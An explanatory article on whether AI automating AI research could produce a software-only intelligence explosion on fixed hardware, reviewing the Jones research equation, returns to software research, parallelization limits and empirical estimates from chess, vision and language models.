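# Could AI improve itself explosively without more computing power? The debate over a software-only intelligence explosion

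## What is a software-only intelligence explosion?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of computer hardware stays the same. It would depend on a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research finds better ways to build AI, the better AI does more research, and each round of improvement may take less time than the last. Researchers disagree about whether the rounds would get shorter. Both sides use similar equations and much the same data, but they differ on the values of a few numbers.

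### Compute, software and the loop

AI progress comes from more compute and better software. Compute is computing power, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or available chips. Companies get more of it by spending more or buying better chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the effect of compute with two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Software covers everything else that makes AI better: the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and the tools that developers build around a finished model.

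An AI company uses training compute to produce models, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including any that work as automated researchers. A shortage of each kind would slow progress at a different point. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), training compute and algorithms together determine how capable the next AI system is, while experiment and inference compute help researchers find the algorithms.

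Software progress is harder to observe than hardware growth, so it is usually measured by how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If this year's methods can match last year's best model with a third of the compute, software has improved threefold. According to Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, almost all the evidence suggests that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. A company that doubles its training compute while software improves threefold increases its effective compute sixfold.

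A developer can use a software improvement to cut the cost of running a model or to build a better one. Forethought treats the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a saving, since the newer model did similar work faster and more cheaply. It treats the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a gain in capability. Both kinds of improvement contribute to the feedback loop, because models that need less computing power allow more automated researchers to run on the same chips, and more capable models make those researchers better.

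The loop closes completely when AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Forethought calls such systems ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). Companies have not reached that point. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

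Full automation would enlarge the research workforce enormously, because AI systems can be copied. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate comes from dividing OpenAI's daily capacity, about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI systems used in one set of tests on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, about a researcher's working day.

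The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, which may not be true at first. Forethought considers a case in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computation needed.

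A sudden increase in the number of researchers would speed up progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, the improvements they find must make the workforce larger or better by enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

### Why leave hardware out?

AI can also help design better chips, and that loop could reinforce the one in software, but it is slower. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often relied on this delay, but it would not prevent an explosion if software alone could sustain the acceleration.

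The software-only version also creates a problem for regulators. Many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or on requiring safety tests for models above some threshold of training compute. If a law applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundredfold improvement in software would let a company build an equally capable model with 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, also warn that companies might concentrate on automating their own research rather than on selling AI to the wider economy, so progress could accelerate before most of the world knew.

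Nobody expects the amount of hardware to stay fixed. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI had more than doubled its compute in the year before they wrote. Fixed hardware is a thought experiment that isolates what software could do by itself. It may also be a fair approximation, because if software improved many times over within months, the chips that arrived in those months would add comparatively little.

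The assumption makes an explosion harder to achieve, so Forethought considers some kind of intelligence explosion more likely than the software-only analysis implies. Epoch AI's more sceptical *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* similarly cautions that software alone has to meet a considerably stronger condition than software and hardware growing together. Someone can consistently reject the software-only explosion and still expect AI progress to become very fast.

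### From Good to the compute-centric model

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object to that last step. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if some other input to research runs short, progress would keep slowing even as machines design better machines.

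In some early mathematical models, the feedback loop worked by improving hardware. Ord recounts that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips. In a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the wider question of whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "go foom" in the slang of the debate.

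Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the disagreement testable. He framed it as a disagreement about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence one gets by using intelligence to produce more. People had drawn opposite conclusions from the same history of human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns, so that each could say which past observations would count against the other's curve.

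Economists already had equations suited to this, which they used to study how research drives growth. In 2023 Davidson published a "compute-centric" model of AI progress, in which effective compute determines how much of the work AI can do, and AI in turn helps improve both hardware and software. The present debate is about a special case that Davidson called a "software singularity", in which AI does all the research and compute stays constant.

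### Who is on each side

Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the impact of AI, has made the main case that a software-only explosion is plausible. Davidson works there. Eth, his co-author in 2025, was at the AI Policy Institute by September 2026. They concluded that an explosion seemed "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant and people did not intervene, but that nobody could be confident either way. Both men also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. That paper calls the evidence preliminary and the evidence on compute mixed.

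The best-known sceptics come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. In 2024 its researchers estimated how much software improves in response to additional research. They found values compatible with an explosion, but they declined to treat them as strong evidence for one, because hardware had grown throughout the period and might have made the software gains possible. Epoch's researchers later argued that even a real acceleration would last only until experiments ran short of compute, an objection that Davidson took up in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

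Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2024 work, have since left Epoch and founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. According to the description of their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the world economy to double every year or two. They still expect AI to bring rapid change, but by a different route.

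Several researchers fit neither camp neatly. In a 2025 article for Epoch, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill mainly argued that everyone's data were too weak. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well cognitive labour (the thinking that goes into research, by people or by AI) can replace compute at AI companies. Wu was at Yale then and was still there in September 2026, by which time Whitfill had moved from MIT to METR, which evaluates AI systems. Both are co-authors of Cunningham and colleagues, as is Phil Trammell, who is at Stanford and Epoch. "Forethought" and "Epoch" have therefore come to refer to positions as much as to employers. The groups also read each other's drafts. Chan and colleagues, for example, thank Ho, Wu and Tom Cunningham for comments.

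The two sides disagree about two quantities. The first is the return to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second is how easily cognitive labour can substitute for experiment compute. A high value of either favours an explosion, but the sceptics think that holding hardware fixed would show that both are low.

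### What counts as an explosion?

People in this debate use the word "explosion" for quite different things, and some of their disagreement comes from that.

The least demanding usage requires only that progress accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. A rise from threefold software progress one year to 3.3-fold the next would qualify if the feedback loop itself produced it. Forethought's definition also requires only acceleration, although Forethought has much larger accelerations in mind.

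Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for something much stronger, in which capabilities become infinite within a finite time. Epoch used the same criterion for a software singularity. The two definitions coincide in the equation most of these researchers use, because any lasting acceleration in it leads to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is due to the form of the equation. Other equations produce growth that eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The claim is that such a curve might describe progress well for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capabilities, before some limit applies.

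A third usage requires software gains of five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold) within a year on the same chips. That would normally take five years if software improved tenfold a year, and more than ten if it improved threefold.

Ho and Whitfill speak in everyday terms of several years of AI progress happening in one. Chan and colleagues speak of years of progress in months or less, and say in a note that they leave a precise criterion to future work. These descriptions are complicated to apply because a year of AI progress currently includes growth in compute as well as improvements in software. With hardware fixed, software would have to account for all of the progress.

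The same events can count as an explosion under one of these definitions but not another. If full automation tripled the pace of progress overnight and the pace then slowly declined, the first year would bring almost three years of progress. Many people would call that an explosion, though nothing accelerated after the initial jump. If the pace of software progress instead rose by a tenth each year, it would accelerate without end, but hardly anyone would notice for a long time.

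Most of the models describe an explosion in efficiency, in which a fixed stock of chips runs ever more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill are less sure how this simplification affects the results. They note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little, and that there is hardly any data on how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is worth.

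## When does AI that improves AI speed up, and when does it slow down?

Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if the automated workforce grows faster than the work needed for each further improvement, and slows down if the work grows faster. The return to software research, r, indicates which happens.

### A company staffed by identical AIs

Forethought imagines a company whose researchers are all identical AI systems. Each system writes one paper a month, and every paper slightly reduces the computing power each system needs, without making the systems any cleverer. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many systems. The company starts with one system, and the first doubling requires two papers, so it takes two months.

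Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers the later doublings take. The table shows four doublings for the company if each needs three times as many papers as the last, and if each needs 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
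| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

If the papers triple, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take almost 19 years. Forethought calls this a "fizzle". If the papers grow only 1.5-fold, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before, and ten of them take about seven and a half months. The doubling times (2 months, 1.5, 1.125 and so on) form a geometric series that adds up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so efficiency in the toy model passes every finite level within eight months.

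Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many papers as the last, from 2 to 4 to 8. The work then grows exactly as fast as the workforce, so every doubling takes two months and efficiency grows exponentially.

### The equation behind the debate

Most of the researchers in this debate replace the papers with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. In Epoch AI's notation it is:

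(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the efficiency of software, and the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate at a given moment. E is the amount of research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes what a company gains by adding researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the speed. Ord explains values below 1 by the "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which researchers duplicate each other's work and struggle to coordinate. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord compares to fishing out a pond. If β is 1 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate of software efficiency halves each time efficiency doubles.

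Full automation on fixed hardware ties E to A, because the number of researchers that a company can run equals its stock of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its software. So E = cA, where c stands for the chips. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (cA)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

Only the last factor changes over time. If λ is larger than β, that factor's exponent is positive, and the growth rate rises as software improves. The growth rate falls if λ is smaller than β and stays constant if the two are equal. Since r is λ/β, the condition for acceleration, λ > β, is the same as r > 1.

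The number of chips appears only in c^λ, alongside θ. A company with ten times as many chips would therefore make faster progress, but whether that progress accelerates would still depend only on r.

The same r appears in the toy model. When λ is 1, integrating Jones's equation shows that doubling efficiency from A to 2A takes work proportional to A^β. Each doubling therefore needs 2^β times as much work as the last, or 2^(1/r) times as much, since r = 1/β in this case. The value of r is about 0.63 if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it needs 1.5 times as many.

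An r of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence, and Epoch sets the case aside. Forethought suggests that people might still keep progress close to steady exponential growth. They could add barriers when AI seemed to be moving too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

### How quickly do the doublings shrink or stretch?

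If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the work needed for the next one by 2^(1/r) and the workforce by 2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

Forethought works through two examples in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.43, or about 1.35, times as long as the last. The second takes 41 days, and the next three take 55, 74 and 100. With r = 3, each doubling takes 2^(−0.67), or about 0.63, times as long as the last. The second takes 19 days, and the next three take 12, 7.6 and 4.8. In this case, the total time never exceeds about 82 days, however many doublings there are.

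Progress could be very fast for a while even if r is 0.7. The first five doublings would take about ten months and make software roughly 30 times as efficient. By Forethought's rough comparison, this may be similar to what the best AI systems now gain in a year from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The second year would bring only about a fourfold improvement. A government that tried to pause AI by freezing the chip supply when AI research became fully automated might therefore get another year of progress at the usual speed.

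Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. Each doubling multiplies the time needed for the next by 2^(β − λ). Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for three fields of AI. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, Chan and colleagues find that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

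That result is uncertain because it uses a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic. They hope their data give a reasonable estimate of the ratio, but they do not trust the separate exponents. With the same ratio and λ set to 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months. However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, which leaves out the sudden gain from a much larger workforce. Including that gain would make everything happen sooner.

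### What does the equation assume?

In this form of the equation, researchers are the only input. Epoch cautions that if progress also requires experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they need, the equation makes an explosion look more likely than it is.

The equation E = cA also assumes that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. This is exactly right if A measures the efficiency of running models. But the existing estimates of r measure training efficiency, and more efficient training gives a company better researchers rather than more of them. To account for this, Forethought counts a gain in capability as a doubling if it adds as much cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition makes the equation consistent but doesn't provide a way to measure such a gain.

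Chan and colleagues call the assumption of proportionality "potentially questionable". If even an enormous number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius, gains in capability would add more to research effort than the equation allows, and the true r would be higher. Ho and Whitfill give a reason r could be lower. If A is supposed to measure intelligence, it has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute. METR (2026), in a note on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, says the most uncertain relationship in that model is the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

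The calculations above also keep r constant. It can't stay above 1 forever, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much. At that limit, further research would achieve nothing, so r would be zero. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. Humans were merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and the first fully automated researchers will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs before adulthood. These points suggest plenty of room for improvement, but they don't show how quickly r would fall along the way.

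Forethought assumes that each doubling of cumulative research doubles software efficiency a fixed number of times, but the relationship might take another form even before efficiency reaches any limit. Forethought defends the assumption partly by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen in a similar way for decades as cumulative production grew. But learning by making things is different from doing research, and Forethought admits that a mistake in this assumption could overturn its whole analysis.

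Finally, the equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain put to use as soon as it is found. In practice, a company has to build and train a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time" and proves that capabilities can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and the total improvement from twelve finite steps is finite.

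Growth could still accelerate, because each round might bring a larger improvement than the last, but the later stages of the calculation are doubtful. With r = 3, the ninth doubling would take less than a day, while training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. For doublings to come that fast, either improvements would have to reach working systems without a long training run, or a single run would have to deliver many doublings at once.

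### Can a million researchers work at the same time?

Ho and Whitfill doubt that Jones's equation applies to such rapid change. Jones wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, the research workforce would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, which economists have never observed.

When stretched this far, the equation implies that a company with enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes, which is plainly wrong. A λ below 1 reduces the benefit of adding researchers but never caps it. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come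 after others.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one would. Trammell calls the tools and methods that let researchers work in parallel "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

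He gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. Today's engineers could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the project, because they have to design, install and test changes, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Better tools can thus raise the limit on how fast productivity improves, but there is still a limit at any given moment.

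AI research has similar limits. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter. A million automated researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects this to be much easier for AI systems than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records immediately. Switching to automated research might therefore raise the limit a great deal, but only once, while the number of researchers would keep growing.

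Whether progress accelerates then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the original result holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

As a simplification, suppose the ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once grows in proportion to A^φ, with φ below 1, and the workforce has already reached it. Replacing cA with A^φ in Jones's equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λφ − β), so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/φ, rather than 1. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, r is about 1.39, so φ has to exceed 0.72. Each doubling of software efficiency would then have to raise the ceiling by at least 65%.

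In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to produce one. Even so, he thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI systems could also become more intelligent, and developers could make them think less alike than people in a team of the same size. He argues that the historical growth rates of software and research effort cannot establish whether an explosion will happen, and are an even weaker guide to when.

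Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could see at what point additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far that point moves when the agents have better coordination tools.

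## How large are the measured returns to software research?

Researchers can already estimate r from decades of human work on improving software. Most published estimates are above 1, which favours an explosion, but the estimate for the field with the best data is slightly below 1. Almost all of the estimates come from Epoch, and Forethought relies on them.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

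The quickest method compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both grow exponentially, the left-hand side of Jones's equation is constant, so A^(−β) · E^λ must be constant as well. That is possible only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E, which gives:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

By this measure, r is above 1 if software efficiency has grown faster than research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tries the method on the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27.

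The division can mislead if growth has not settled into a steady pattern. For example, a team might keep improving its program without ever hiring anyone. Its research effort would not have grown, so dividing by that growth would make r infinite, even if the team was quickly running out of ideas.

For this reason, Erdil and colleagues prefer to fit Jones's equation directly to the data, with a random term added because progress is uneven. When they have many observations, they choose the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. When they have very few, they start with a wide range of possible values and use the data to narrow it.

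### The evidence from chess

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. With each update, its developers estimate how many points the program has gained on the Elo scale, which rates the strength of chess players. They have also worked out how many points it gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues used both estimates to convert chess strength into software efficiency, with a gain of about 99 points counting as a doubling. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

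Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so simple division gives an r of about 2.4. The full statistical fit gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for an explosion. However, the threshold is only slightly more than one standard error above the lower estimate, so the chess data don't rule out an explosion.

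The data contain some evidence that testing speeds up progress. If testing had no effect, a pattern this strong would appear only about four times in a thousand. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model with and without this effect to the first 80% of the data, then used each version to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable with the effect as without it, which they consider only a slight advantage.

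The chess estimate could not be corrected for the possibility that developers ran more tests when they saw promising ideas, which could bias it either way. Tests take computing power as well as thought, so the estimate mixes the effects of experiments and cognitive labour. In a software-only explosion, only the supply of cognitive labour would be sure to grow.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

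Erdil and colleagues also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) and linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under given constraints). For each, they had one average rate of software progress. They measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

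| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Fast progress does not necessarily mean a high r. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a higher r, because the number of people writing about them grew even more slowly.

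All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and the growth rate behind that estimate was derived indirectly. Erdil and colleagues based it on a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware, and on the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

The estimate for computer vision matters most to the debate because vision is the closest of the four to today's leading AI systems. It uses a nine-month doubling time from Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which analysed about a hundred image-recognition models. OpenAI had earlier found a 16-month doubling time for 2012 to 2019. If the number of authors grew at the same rate in both periods, simple division gives an r of about 1.45 with Epoch's figure and 0.8 with OpenAI's. Two reasonable measurements of progress in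 the same field can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

With so little data, the starting assumptions also matter. Before looking at any growth rate, Erdil and colleagues assumed a median r of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37. One observation narrowed this range considerably, but they could not use it to check whether Jones's equation fits the field. They caution that their intervals don't capture all the uncertainty. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI gave the most weight to chess but still thought it very plausible that the returns to software research exceed 1.

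### Is software unusual?

These values are several times higher than those for the whole economy. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the United States, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 from the same data using their own method. If AI research were like research in general, a software-only explosion would be very unlikely.

But the economy-wide figure is uncertain. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 66 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity.

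An economy-wide average also hides large differences between technologies. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and colleagues, reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought warns that both may be somewhat too high. These estimates are high despite the 18-fold increase in researchers because chips improved by a much larger factor. An r well above 1 would therefore not be unique to software.

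### Estimates for language models

The 2024 study did not cover language models, the field that matters most. Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to them in 2025. They counted papers instead of authors, so that more productive researchers would carry more weight, and included only papers that OpenAlex lists under both natural language processing and deep learning.

Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% interval lies entirely above 1. It is the most direct evidence that r is high enough for an explosion, since language models are likely to be the systems that automate AI research. But Ho and Whitfill again had only an average rate of software progress, about threefold a year, and had to assume it was constant. They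 made a separate estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute, which avoids counting papers but depends on how much compute contributes to research.

### Why did Forethought raise its estimate and then lower it?

Forethought used Epoch's values for chess and the four other fields rather than collecting new data on research effort in AI. It gave vision the most weight and added that preliminary internal work at Epoch suggested an r at least as high for language models.

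Forethought's only separate estimate is for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7%. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Forethought says to take this figure "with an especially large grain of salt". In chess, the same kind of division overestimated r almost threefold.

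Forethought then argued that r must be higher for AI software as a whole than for training efficiency alone. Suppose that doubling cumulative research doubles both training efficiency and the benefit of post-training, the improvements that developers make after the main training run. These gains multiply, so software becomes four times as good. That is two doublings, so r is 2 rather than 1.

A single post-training technique often improves performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and developers have also made models produce text faster. Forethought estimated that these additional gains might raise r by up to a factor of two. It allowed up to another factor of two for new capabilities that measures of efficiency miss, such as ChatGPT's ability to hold a useful conversation. With both adjustments, its best guess for r rose to between 1 and 4.

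Forethought then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the past improvements came while compute was growing. Researchers could run more and larger experiments each year, and each new scale of hardware may have given them new discoveries that were easy to make. They would have neither advantage on fixed hardware.

All of these adjustments are judgements, and Forethought presents them that way. Its final range runs from 0.5 to 2, which is proportionally as far below the threshold of 1 as above it. Chan and colleagues instead used Ho and Whitfill's estimates without adjustment and treated compute as a separate potential bottleneck.

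### How fast is software improving?

Every estimate of r depends on an estimate of software progress. For language models, the usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The first version of their paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The published version gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which means software could be improving anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

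*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in 2026, compares the central figure with a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an academic estimate of about threefold. Both seem to support the central figure, but the academic estimate is based on falling prices for using AI models, so it doesn't measure the compute needed for training.

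Later estimates have mostly been higher. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Anson Ho collected central estimates of 3, 6, 10, 16 and 20 times a year, with error bars running from about 1.1 to 300. Some researchers pick a level of capability and track how much compute was used to train the models that reach it. Others fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. Both approaches have little data to work with, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and models soon reach the top scores on most tests.

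The first approach can produce absurd results when it relies on only a few models. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models, software would improve fivefold every month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year.

Ho's best guess is tenfold progress a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though he admits that his answer might change from one day to the next. He also argues that correcting the old threefold figure should raise r "several-fold". But if research effort is unchanged, r only roughly doubles, because it is proportional to the number of doublings a year, which rises from 1.6 at threefold progress to 3.3 at tenfold.

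The table applies this rule to language models, starting from Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 at threefold progress.

| Software progress per year | Doublings per year | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 6.8 |

On this calculation, r stays above 1 throughout Ho's 80% interval. It would fall below 1 only if software improved less than about 1.8-fold a year, the rate at which research effort would be growing.

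The higher values call for caution. Ho's tenfold figure already includes post-training, so adding Forethought's full increase for post-training would double-count it. Ho also suspects that progress may have accelerated recently. If so, dividing the recent rate by the average growth of research effort over a longer period would give the wrong answer.

Slower estimates often measure something narrower. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They note that this excludes how well models perform real tasks and how much the gains depend on scale. They also list the growth of AI companies' own algorithmic efficiency among the biggest unknowns, though the companies could measure it much better than outsiders can.

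### Which way do the errors push r?

Counting papers in one field misses ideas from elsewhere. For example, many language models use residual connections, a design that owes much to computer vision. A broader count of research would usually grow more slowly, because new fields start small and expand quickly. The same software progress would then have taken fewer doublings of effort, so the true r would be higher. Ho and Whitfill think this is possible, but note that outside ideas may be less useful if nobody has shown they work at the scale of the largest models.

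Paper counts also miss unpublished work at AI companies, which have been almost doubling their staff each year. Including these people could raise the estimated growth in research effort and lower the estimate of r. It might not fall far, since threefold annual software progress would still imply an r of about 1.6 if effort doubled every year. But if a booming field attracts less able researchers on average, effective effort grows more slowly than the number of authors, and r is higher than estimated.

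The measurements of software progress may contain larger errors. The 2024 language-model study assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best software, some of the gains from software are counted as gains from compute, and r comes out too low, whereas r comes out too high if companies with less compute compensate with better software. Ho reports Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than the study found, which would reduce an r of 1.9 to about 0.2. Ho calls this objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

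Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which inflates estimates of software progress and therefore of r. Ho thinks the effect is fairly modest, because models that improve on tests usually improve at other work too. Existing estimates also miss some of the progress, which lowers r, because there are too few public figures on post-training compute to measure a trend.

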